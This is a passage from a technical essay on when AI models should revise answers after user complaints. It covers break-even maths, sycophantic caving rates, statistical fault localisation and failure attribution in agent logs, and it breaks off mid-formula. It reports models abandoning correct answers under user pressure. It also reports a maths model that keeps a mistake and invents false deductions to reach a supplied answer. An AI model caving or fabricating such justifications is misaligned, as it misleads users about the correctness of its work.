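In a hypothetical case, a model gets 80% of answers right, and users complain about 40% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. If the model reacts to a challenge as OLMo-2 did on ARC, its correction rate is 36.8% and its cave rate is 12.8%. The table shows what happens to 100 answers under these assumptions.

| | Challenge every answer | Revise only after a complaint |
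|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers revised | 20 | 8 |
| Right answers revised | 80 | 4 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Right answers lost | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Net change | −2.9 | +2.4 |

Only 4 of the 12 answers that drew a complaint were right, so a′ is 33%, well below the break-even accuracy of 74.2%. The system misses the other 12 wrong answers because nobody complained about them, but it also leaves the other 76 right answers unchanged.

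Revision can help even if complaints are not very reliable. Rearranging the condition shows that it helps when w/r is greater than ak/((1 − a)c), which is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers corrected when every answer is challenged. Here that ratio is 10.2/7.4, so a complaint only has to be more than about 1.4 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. In the invented case it is 8 times as likely.

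For some models, complaints must be much more reliable for revision to help. GPT-5.2 lost 72 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones after "Are you sure?", so on those questions a complaint would have to be more than 12 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "You are wrong!", the figure is about 8.5. The complaints in the invented case would not be reliable enough for either model. An automatic detector makes the requirement harder to meet because each time it mistakes a satisfied user for a dissatisfied one, the system revises another right answer.

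### Whether the rates apply to real complaints

The calculation assumes that the model fixes wrong answers and abandons correct ones at the same rates for answers that draw complaints as for answers in general. The errors that users notice may be easier to fix, because a mistake that is obvious to a user may also be easy for the model to detect when it rechecks the answer. They may also be harder to fix, for instance when an expert spots a gap in the model's knowledge that rechecking can't fill.

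A model may be especially likely to abandon right answers that users complain about. If users object mainly when a question is ambiguous or the answer is surprising, the model may be less confident in those answers too. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, a user's mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's repeated answers were divided than when they all agreed. High confidence doesn't fully protect a right answer. In Lee's long-reply test, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

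In the invented case, revision would still help even if either rate were far off. With the correction rate fixed, the cave rate on complained-about answers would have to reach 74% before revision stopped helping. With the cave rate fixed, the correction rate would have to fall to 6%. Some models come close to these figures. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that, when told it was wrong, abandoned 22–32% of its right answers at different stages of training and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. For revision to help that model, complaints would have to be correct about four times in five.

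*Reasoning Jury* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it measured both rates on the flagged answers. A panel of models, standing in for the user, checked 1,920 solutions, of which 80% were right. It flagged 372 of the 384 wrong solutions and 505 of the right ones. A model then retried the flagged solutions using detailed feedback. It corrected 48.7% of the wrong ones and made 3.6% of the right ones wrong, which raised overall accuracy from 80% to 88.5%. Retrying helped even though more than half of the flags were false alarms, because the model rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A bare complaint contains much less information than the panel's feedback, so its correction rate would probably be lower.

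The test format also affects the rates. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Qwen3-4B followed a user's wrong suggestion on 4.7% of the questions it had answered correctly in multiple-choice format, but on 35.6% when it answered in free text. Another language model graded the free-text answers, so grading errors may explain some of the gap, but a multiple-choice test could greatly underestimate how often a chatbot caves.

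When the user suggests an answer, how often a model changes its own depends on whether the suggestion is right. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures how well models tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Its score is the share of wrong answers they replace with a right suggestion minus the share of right answers they give up for a wrong one. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) applied this measure to ten models. GPT-4o accepted 79.9% of right suggestions and 8.3% of wrong ones, while the small model SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion and so scored zero. By the break-even rule, even SmolLM3-3B would gain from listening to users whose corrections were right more than half the time.

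### Costs and other responses

A new answer takes time and computation, and the user has to read again. In the invented case, the system makes 12 revisions to gain 2.4 correct answers, or about five revisions for each one. Shorter replies would save time, but in Lee's tests they removed the benefit.

Losing a right answer may also matter more than correcting a wrong one. Zhang therefore multiplies the losses by a weight λ, and then subtracts a penalty for the extra computation. In the invented case, revising after complaints stops being worthwhile once a lost right answer counts for more than 5.75 corrections, even without the computation penalty. In the database example, replacing a safe command with one that deletes every account could easily be that bad.

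A system can also use the model's own confidence to decide when to revise. Zhang trained a program to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. On yes/no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the program decided when to revise. On a causal reasoning test, however, always revising raised another model's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the program blocked the useful revisions and left the score at 56.1%. These results are exploratory and come from tests without users, so they don't show how much the model's confidence would add to a user's complaint as a signal for revising.

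Asking the user what is wrong is often better than revising at once, especially after an unexplained complaint about a long answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a note with relevant evidence after a wrong answer. On average, the models corrected 54–64% of their errors, and 40–56% when the user presented the same evidence as their own opinion. Less detailed feedback also helps. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the problem in 81.7% of cases without feedback, 84.9% when the user said only that the answer was wrong, and 90.9% when the user said what the problem was. But a question means the user has to write another message, and some users won't know what is wrong. When a new answer is quick to produce and easy to check, as with a caption or a short email, trying again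 may be less trouble.

If the complaint is probably mistaken, the model can keep its answer and explain it. For example, a database user who expected an empty table needs an explanation of why the active accounts are still there, not a new command. The model should check its answer first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did this by redoing the arithmetic. A general instruction to think again is less dependable. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested models under pressure from other models, not users, and found that reasoning or reflecting before a revision did not reliably prevent harmful changes while keeping good ones.

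When a model explains a wrong answer, the answer can become harder to correct. Huang and Zhang placed a full derivation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn and found that this made the model more likely to keep a right answer, but under mild disputes a flawed derivation also made it more likely to keep a wrong one. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports a similar effect on questions where the model was unsure. When the conversation contained the model's full reasoning for a wrong answer, a note naming the right answer led to a correction 23.3% of the time, compared with 43.9% when the conversation contained only the model's conclusion. Adding reasons to the note raised the 23.3% to 71.4%, so a user who disagrees with an explanation has a much better chance of correcting the model by saying why.

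## How much a bare complaint says about where the error is

A complaint can justify a new answer without showing which part of the old one needs to change. In the database example, one of eight steps contains the faulty command. If each step is equally likely to be wrong, finding the faulty one takes three bits of information. Each bit is the answer to a yes/no question that halves the possibilities, from eight steps to four, then two, then one. In general, finding one wrong step among n equally likely ones takes log₂ n bits.

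"That's wrong" makes an error more likely but provides none of the three bits needed to locate an error among eight steps. The user would have the same reason to write it whichever step was wrong, so if there is an error, each step still has a one-in-eight chance of containing it. "That would delete accounts I need" provides two bits if only two of the steps delete anything, and "step six is wrong" provides all three.

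### Visible and hidden errors

In practice, some steps are more likely to go wrong than others, and users notice some errors more readily than others. Suppose that exactly one step is wrong. Let pᵢ be the chance that it is step i before anyone complains, and vᵢ the chance that a user notices and objects if step i is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that step i is at fault after a complaint is

P(i | complaint) = pᵢvᵢ / (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ)

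If users are equally likely to notice an error in any step, the v terms cancel and the complaint doesn't change the estimate of where the error is. Otherwise, the complaint makes it more likely that the error is in a step where errors are easy to see.

For example, an answer might have two steps. The first selects the inactive accounts and may use the wrong date, which few users would spot. The second exports the list to a file, and if this step is wrong, the user sees an error message.

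| | Selecting the accounts | Exporting the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the wrong step | 75% | 25% |
| Chance that the user objects if it is wrong | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of being wrong and drawing a complaint | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| Chance of being the wrong step after a complaint | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of being the wrong step if nobody complains | 96% | 4% |

After the complaint, the model should check the export first, even though selection errors are three times as common. It is no more certain than before, since it has gone from 75% confidence that the error is in the selection step to 75% confidence that it is in the export. Of every 100 wrong answers, 75 have the error in the selection step, but users object to only seven or eight of those, so a developer who relied on complaints would mostly fix export errors.

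Real conversations contain errors with a low v. In the confidence traps that Potts and Sudhof describe, the model often attaches an invented claim to a real-sounding source, and precise details make the claim look certain. A user who could check the source might object, but most users have no reason to check it.

Nobody knows v for a particular step, so the formula is hard to apply exactly, but steps can often be ranked roughly by v. A crash is easier to notice than a wrong date, and an answer in the wrong language is easier to notice than a wrong citation. The formula also assumes that the complaint is justified. If a third of complaints are about correct answers, as in the earlier hypothetical, each of eight equally suspect steps has about an 8% chance of being wrong, not 12.5%.

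### Using what the model already knows

The model can supply the missing information. A complaint may prompt it to reread its eight steps, and what it has learned about SQL may let it identify a delete command without a condition as dangerous. If it then assigns a 90% probability to step six being wrong and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other seven steps, only about 0.75 bits of the original three are still missing.

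A bare complaint helps a model locate an error only if the model can recognise the error when it rereads its answer. That is a reasonable assumption for a slip, such as a forgotten condition, but not for something the model never learned. If it learned the wrong date for a treaty, the sentence with the date will seem as correct on the second reading as on the first.

Conspicuous details can also mislead a model. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, describe a team of AI agents that had to find a figure in a student paper about feeding a dragon. The failure began at step 3, when the team searched the web with an inaccurate description, and the team never recovered. That search looked ordinary in the log, and a language model looking for the cause instead picked a later attempt to read a file, where the words "Error" and "file not found" appeared.

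### Replacing half the steps at a time

A user who can't say which step is wrong may still be able to tell whether a changed answer works. For an eight-step answer, the system could replace steps one to four with new versions and ask the user to try the result. If the problem disappears, the error was in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. Two more rounds identify the step. Programmers use a related method called delta debugging, which *SemLoc* (2026) describes as isolating the difference between a passing and a failing run.

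This binary search gets three bits from three yes/no judgements, but it needs several things to be true:

- Only one step is wrong. With errors in steps two and six, the answer still fails after the system replaces steps one to four, and it fails again if the system restores those and replaces five and six. The search then moves on to steps seven and eight, which are both correct.
- The replacements are right and fit the remaining steps. The same model usually writes them, so it may repeat the mistake or rename a table that a later step uses.
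- The user judges every version correctly. A user who is right 90% of the time gets all three judgements right only 73% of the time. Trying each version three times and taking the majority raises this to 92% if the mistakes are independent, but takes nine trials.
- Trying a version does no harm. The database user would have to try each version on a copy of the data.

Most users rarely press a feedback button, so few are likely to test three versions of an answer. If the user knows which step went wrong, asking them takes much less effort, since one reply can supply all three bits. Binary search is more practical when an automatic test can judge each version. *TrajAudit* (2026) mentions a different use of the term, in which a language model searches the log of a failed run by repeatedly halving it. That may reduce how much the model has to read at once, but it produces no new evidence, because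 nobody changes a step and reruns the task.

### Pooling complaints from many users

One user's complaint doesn't show which step is more likely to be wrong, but complaints from thousands of users might. If people who received a particular command complain much more often than people who received a different one, that command is a likely source of the error. Software engineers call this approach statistical fault localisation. They record which parts of a program ran and whether each run succeeded, then look for parts that are more common in the failed runs.

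Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, developed a version that works with one success-or-failure bit per run. The program also records whether certain conditions were true, such as whether a variable was empty. For a condition P, let F(P) be the number of failed runs in which it was true and S(P) the number of successful ones. Then

Failure(P) = F(P) / (F(P) + S(P))

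is the share of runs that failed when P was true. This measure alone can incriminate an innocent step. Suppose a program checks whether a variable f is empty, and if it is, sets another variable x to 0 and then crashes when it tries to use f. Every run that sets x to 0 crashes, so "x is 0" has a Failure score of 100%, even though it has nothing to do with the crash. The program was already certain to crash when it reached that line.

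Liblit and colleagues therefore subtract Context(P), the share of failures among all runs that checked P, whether it was true or false:

Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

For "x is 0", both terms are 100%, so the difference is zero. For "f is empty", Context is lower because successful runs also make that check, so the difference is positive and the condition stays on the list.

The same calculation could work for complaints. Suppose 400 users each receive an answer that deletes accounts, and 100 of these answers lack the condition. Users object to 40 of the 100 and to 15 of the other 300. Failure for the missing condition is 40% and Context is 55 out of 400, or about 14%, so Increase is about 26 points. A line confirming that the deletion has finished, which appears in all 400 answers, has an Increase of zero.

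Liblit and colleagues ran five programs about 32,000 times each. For a music player, keeping only conditions with a positive Increase cut the number from 857,384 to 537. To keep one common bug from hiding the others, they then took the top-ranked condition, discarded every run in which it was true, and ranked the remaining conditions again, which left 15. In a plagiarism detector with nine planted bugs, the top eight conditions covered all seven bugs that caused failures.

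Some conditions predicted failures from many different bugs, so they didn't help locate any of them. One such condition was the use of many command-line options, because each option brings in more code that could fail. Long chatbot answers would probably cause the same problem, since they give users more to object to.

Pooling can't reveal an error that nobody reports. One bug in the plagiarism detector never occurred during the tests, and another occurred but never caused a failure by itself. Liblit and colleagues accept this because a bug that never causes a problem isn't worth fixing. That reasoning doesn't apply to complaints, because a wrong medicine dose can hurt a patient who never questions it. Another planted bug produced wrong output without a crash, and the researchers could label those runs as failures only because they had a correct version of the program for comparison. Complaints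 label failures less completely than that comparison does, and the gap in complaint rates between two versions of a step depends on v as well as on which version is wrong.

The method also needs answers that differ, because if every user receives the same faulty command, there is no group without that command for comparison. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) gives a small example, a program that should return the middle of three numbers. Its faulty line also runs in tests that pass, and the method gives that line the same rank as a correct line next to it.

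The number of users needed depends on how often they complain. By a standard calculation, about 20 answers of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference between complaint rates of 40% and 5%. Detecting a difference between 2% and 1% would take about 2,300 of each, and more if the developer is comparing many steps at once. Pooling therefore suits common requests to a popular chatbot. It mainly helps future users, since the complaints arrive after the answers.

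For a single user, the system can rerun the task instead. Ge and colleagues repeated the dragon task four times and got two more failures and two successes. The failed runs often contained the poor web search, while the successes usually contained a better one. The Ochiai score, a standard measure, is the number of failed runs with an action divided by the square root of (all failed runs × all runs with the action). An action found in all three failures and neither success scores 1. The file-reading step occurred only in the original run, so it scores 1/√3, or 0.58. Ge and colleagues' variant of this method picked the responsible action in 29% of 184 failures, better than the 12 methods they compared it with.

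Reruns need a reliable way to tell success from failure, and a user who has complained once is unlikely to grade several more attempts. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that agents often repair their own mistakes, so a successful run can contain the same error that made another run fail. *TrajAudit* adds that comparing actions alone overlooks an agent's written reasoning, which is important evidence in coding tasks.

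### The grades of request people use with each other

Listeners in human conversation start a repair in three ways. A more specific request or offer tends to be longer, but the speaker has less to say in reply. In the recordings that Dingemanse and colleagues collected, requests like "Huh?" averaged 3.7 written characters and usually led the speaker to repeat the whole turn. Requests like "Who?" averaged 10.4 characters and usually led the speaker to repeat only the missing part. Offers like "You mean John?" averaged 13.0 characters and usually led to a simple "yeah".

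People don't always ask for clarification with "Huh?", even though it takes the least effort. In these recordings, they used that kind of request 39% of the time when nothing had interfered with the conversation and 78% when there was noise. They used it less after a long turn (31%) or when other talk had come in between (16%). Dingemanse and colleagues suggest that "Huh?" depends on coming directly after the words it refers to. A chatbot's answer may run to several hundred words, so "wrong" is a poor way to refer to any part of it.

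When a first request failed, people tended to become more specific. After an unsuccessful "Huh?", the next request was equally open only about 17% of the time. If chatbot users behave the same way, a second complaint should narrow down the error's location more than the first. That is uncertain, because the recordings were of families and friends talking to each other. In those conversations, the whole repair took no longer, on average, than the turn it repaired, whereas a bare complaint to a chatbot can produce another long answer that the user has to read in full.

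### Planted errors and four levels of feedback

The experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much each level of detail is worth. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then planted one error in each answer and changed as little else as possible. It did this four times per request, once for each kind of error:

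- It swapped a cause and its effect.
- It left out an essential detail, as in the database example.
- It replaced one name or number with a related but wrong one, such as one Python library with another.
- It reversed a piece of logic, so that an installation would go ahead only if the user was not an administrator.

In a human check of 64 of these answers, 92% were clearly wrong. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the feedback and was told to keep it short, casual and slightly lazy. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the planted error. It always saw the full correction, which made its task easier than the disputed one of choosing the better of two answers.

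| Feedback | Example | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | "Doesn't work." | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| The problem | "Seems like a step is missing." | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The solution | "You forgot to import json." | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, a bare complaint produced about a third of the improvement that the full solution did. The complaint contained little or no information about where the error was, so the models must have worked that out themselves. The gain was small partly because the models without feedback were already instructed to look for gaps and inaccuracies in their answers.

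These figures are approximate. The rates for the two middle levels come from a smaller sample of 100 answers for each kind of error. The rates given earlier for Gemini 3 Flash, from a separate breakdown in the paper, are 2 to 5 points lower. The paper's text also gives lower rates for Qwen3-8B, at 42.7% with no feedback and 77.9% with the solution. The order of the levels is the same in each case.

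In the breakdown by kind of error, a bare complaint raised the success rate by about 6 points for each of three kinds. For swapped causes and effects, it lowered the rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. With about 100 answers, that drop is only about five answers and may be chance. The phrase "makes no sense" may instead have led the model to look for something more obvious than a reversed explanation.

The levels do not separate location from other information. Feedback that counts as naming the problem includes both "Check your if statement", which gives only the place, and "seems like a step is missing", which gives only the kind of fault. Some sample complaints at the vaguest level, such as "Incomplete." and "Wrong logic.", also hint at what to look for.

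The 86.3% figure probably overstates how often a model can find its own errors unaided, because planted errors are likely easier to find. Gemini 3 Flash made each planted error by altering a good answer, and the surrounding text still supported the original version. When a model makes a mistake because it lacks a fact, the rest of its answer may be consistent with the mistake.

### Repeated attempts with different feedback

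Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, compared kinds of feedback over several attempts. They gave a model up to K attempts at each task. After each failure, its next prompt contains the task, every earlier attempt and the feedback on each. The run ends when an attempt passes, and Seq@K is the share of tasks the model solves.

The baseline is Pass@K, in which the model makes K independent attempts and sees neither its earlier answers nor any feedback. This control is necessary because extra attempts raise the chance of success even without feedback. For example, a model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

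The vaguest feedback, which the paper calls binary, says only that the attempt failed. For code, it reads, "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." More detailed feedback shows the failed tests or comes from another model acting as a critic. Only some critics could see the grading criteria. Because only failed attempts receive feedback, a complaint in this protocol is never mistaken.

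One set of tasks required reasoning with specialist knowledge, and each answer had to meet a list of criteria. For example, one task was to review a podcast for ethical and safety problems while meeting 18 requirements, such as checking that the podcast's statistics had sources and rating severity with three set labels. Five models attempted 30 tasks each. Yen and colleagues took the criteria that the first attempt failed and counted how many the best later attempt met.

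| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and "failed" | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the criteria | 73.8% |

Binary feedback was no better than trying again. The difference of 2.1 points could easily be due to chance (95% interval −11.5 to +5.8). A detailed critique was equally unhelpful unless the critic had the grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 77% of its failures when it critiqued its own answers with those criteria, so the gain did not depend on a more capable critic.

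Several of the helpful critics only asked questions, such as whether the severity labels followed the expected scheme throughout the podcast review. Such a question shows the model where the error is but not how to correct it. After this kind of feedback, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6 Max each met 70–75% of the criteria they had previously failed, which suggests that much of their difficulty had been in locating the errors.

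The results were different for code. Four models attempted 85 programming tasks from two benchmarks, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, with five attempts at each. The table gives the share of tasks they solved.

| Model and benchmark | Independent attempts | Told "failed" | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MBPP Pro | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, HumanEval Pro | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
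| Gemini 3 Flash, MBPP Pro | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HumanEval Pro | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MBPP Pro | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, HumanEval Pro | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, MBPP Pro | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, HumanEval Pro | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Binary feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success by 17 points on one benchmark and 26 on the other. Yen and colleagues attribute the gains to Sonnet's ability to work out for itself why its code failed. The problem statement usually specifies what the program should do, so once a complaint prompts the model to look for an error, it can trace its code through an example and find where the behavior differs from what the problem requires.

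The same message barely helped DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, so its value depends on the model as well as the task. Gemini 3 Flash gained 8 to 10 points from the message, but nearly matched Sonnet on MBPP Pro when given the failed tests. Gemini could apparently correct most of its errors but was less able to find them. Qwen3 Coder Flash still failed many tasks when given the test results, and sometimes resubmitted the same code, so finding the error was not its only difficulty.

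Rereading the answer helped less on the specialist tasks because the model could not identify which requirements it had missed. An answer that meets 17 of 18 requirements is marked "failed", just like one that meets none. GPT-5.2's first podcast review missed four of the 18. Even given that number, identifying which four takes nearly 12 bits of information if all 3,060 possible sets are equally likely. Averaged over six models, whole-task success on these tasks was only about 1 point higher with binary feedback than with independent attempts.

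Part of Sonnet's gain may have come from seeing its earlier code rather than from learning that the code had failed. In the independent attempts, the model was given neither, and Yen and colleagues did not test showing it an earlier answer without saying that the answer had failed. The planted-error experiment better isolates the effect of the complaint because the model saw the old answer in every condition.

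### Whether a critic with the criteria resembles a user

Yen and colleagues justify their informed critics by arguing that users often know how an answer fell short, which is true of many requests. Someone who asked for a short email can tell when the draft is too long, and a developer can paste in a failed test that contains the same details as the most helpful feedback in the coding experiment. For questions of taste and purpose, the user is the best available source of the criteria for judging an answer.

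Users who ask for facts or expert advice, however, often do so because they don't know the answer, so they may resemble the critic without the criteria, whose feedback helped no more than another attempt. A person reviewing a podcast might notice inconsistent labels but not an outdated statistic. In the formula, the informed critic has a high v for every criterion, while a user has a high v for some and a v close to zero for others.

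Suppose a user points out half of the failed criteria. If the model repairs those at the informed critic's rate of 73.8% and the rest at the independent attempts' rate of 36.5%, it repairs about 55% overall. This is only an illustration, since an ordinary user's comments would probably be less precise than the critic's.

A user's wishes can also conflict with the criteria. In one specialist task, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest-training plan. The criteria require the model to refuse and to give the user's gender as the reason. The informed critic asks for a clearer refusal, but a real user would be more likely to complain about being refused at all.

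## Finding the faulty step in a long answer or agent run

When a user says only that an answer is wrong, the model has to find the error itself, which gets harder as the work gets longer. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by browsing the web, running code or using other tools, may take more than a hundred steps, and its user often sees only the result.

### The decisive error and its consequences

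Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake in a failed run decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. The test leaves the earlier steps unchanged and adjusts the later ones to follow from the correction. If several mistakes pass, they choose the earliest.

The decisive error is often harder to notice than what follows it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, give the example of a browsing agent that clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and goes astray again in later steps while trying to recover. As with the inaccurate web search in the dragon task, the wrong click looks ordinary in the log and the failed recovery attempts stand out, but the agent would not have needed to recover if it had clicked the right link.

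Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. An agent bases each step on the ones before it, so after a mistake it works from false information. This may lead to error messages, contradictions or repeated attempts, but sometimes there is no visible trouble. In another of their examples, a team of agents had to find what three carriers charge to mail a DVD to Colombia. At step 8, the browsing agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL, opened a FedEx rate tool instead and returned an empty form. The agent in charge recorded FedEx as done, and every later step relied on that record.

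### Errors in short chains of reasoning

Researchers first studied the problem on much shorter chains of steps. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the five, at least three people checked each solution and stopped at the first wrong step, since later steps might be wrong only because of it. The checkers agreed with each other almost perfectly. For the fifth, which involved matching brackets, a program did most of the checking.

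Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct when it judged each step separately. But when questioned more closely, the models also began to report mistakes in solutions that had none.

To test correction separately, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake and used a method called backtracking. The model kept the steps before the mistake and rewrote the faulty step with more randomness, taking up to eight attempts to produce a different version. It then completed the solution from there. For comparison, the researchers also had PaLM 2 backtrack from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right.

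| Puzzle | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Backtracking to the known location of the mistake corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as restarting from a random point. Most wrong answers still stayed wrong, and backtracking also made some right answers wrong when their reasoning contained a mistake. On shuffled objects, it made 6.7% of the right answers wrong, so by the break-even rule it helps only when fewer than about 87% of the initial answers are right.

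Tyen and colleagues also simulated error locators with different levels of accuracy. On most puzzles, once the locator was right 60–70% of the time, the share of wrong answers that backtracking corrected exceeded the share of right answers it made wrong. A system that backtracks only after a complaint could probably use a less accurate locator, because a larger share of the answers it retries would be wrong.

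These models are long out of date, and their successors solve such puzzles far more reliably, but finding someone else's mistake is a partly separate skill. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models incorrect solutions to 1,002 grade-school problems and 2,077 harder ones, and asked for the first wrong step. In one condition, the model was also given a correct reference solution. In another, it first used the reference to correct the solution, keeping the original method and changing only what was wrong, and then compared the two versions.

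| Model and problems | No reference | Reference solution | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade school | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, harder | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, grade school | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, harder | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, grade school | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, harder | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

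GPT-4o missed the first error in more than a third of the easier problems and more than half of the harder ones, even with a correct solution to compare against. This is partly because two solutions to the same problem may take different steps. In one example, the incorrect solution took six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the correct one took three steps and used no unknown. A corrected version of the incorrect solution keeps its structure, so the first difference is easier to see.

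Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, did worse with this help on the easier set. It often kept the original mistake and added false deductions later to reach the known answer. A user who supplies only the right answer may likewise get a revision that ends correctly but still contains the faulty step.

The models tended to place a misunderstanding of the question at a much later step than the one where it occurred, but showed no such bias when they misplaced calculation errors. This matters for complaints because when a model misunderstands a user's request, every later step in its answer may be consistent with the misunderstanding.

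### Starting from a failed outcome

Agent logs are longer and messier than mathematics solutions. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer real-world questions. In 126 of them, a program assembled the team and the run lasted at most 10 steps. The other 58 came from a hand-designed system and averaged about 52 steps, with a maximum of 130. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the decisive errors, and were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels before discussing them.

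The researchers compared three ways of prompting a model to find the error:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half, without rerunning the task.

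Reading the whole log at once was the best method for naming the responsible agent, which GPT-4o did correctly in about half of the runs, but the worst for naming the step. When GPT-4o was not given the right answer to the original question, none of the three methods found the step in the short runs more often than random guessing, which Zhang and colleagues put at 19%. On the longest logs, of 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never found it.

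Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent commercial models directly which step was faulty. The table compares some of their results with those of other methods on the same benchmark, including SOAP, developed by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, and ErrorProbe, in which one model proposes an explanation and others check it. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the labelled step.

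| Method and model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search, GPT-4o | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Binary search, GPT-5 | 41.8% | 21.8% |
| ErrorProbe, GPT-5 | 49.2% | 16.1% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Direct question, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
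| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The best of these methods find the faulty step in about half of short runs and two in five long ones. These results come from different, small samples of the benchmark. Opus 4.8's 39.3% is 11 of 28 long runs, one more than Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, and its 95% interval is roughly 24% to 58%. The ranking of the leading methods is therefore uncertain, but the improvement since GPT-4o is clear.

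Naming the right agent remains easier than naming the right step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs and the right step in 36%. This is accurate enough for a developer who wants to know which agent to improve, but not for a system that has to restart the run from the faulty step.

A much larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its creators planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know what caused each failure. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as in the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

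### How SOAP traces a failure back

SOAP doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It uses the numbers inside a model as the model reads the log. It also needs a collection of other failed runs, though nobody has to mark the faulty steps in them. The method has five stages:

1. A model such as Qwen3.5-9B reads the collected runs. For each step, SOAP averages the model's internal activations over the words of that step, which turns the step into a long list of numbers.
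2. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which these lists vary. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the directions mostly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP keeps a band of neighbouring directions.
3. In the run under investigation, SOAP measures how strongly each step lies along those directions. If q is the average squared strength, the step's score is S = 1/q, so a step that fits the usual pattern poorly gets a high score.
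4. SOAP estimates how much each later step depends on each earlier one. It uses the model's attention, the weight that the model gives to earlier words as it processes later ones. Let wᵢₜ be the weight that step t gives to step i.
5. SOAP adds evidence from the later steps to the score of the step they depended on. The final score of step i is

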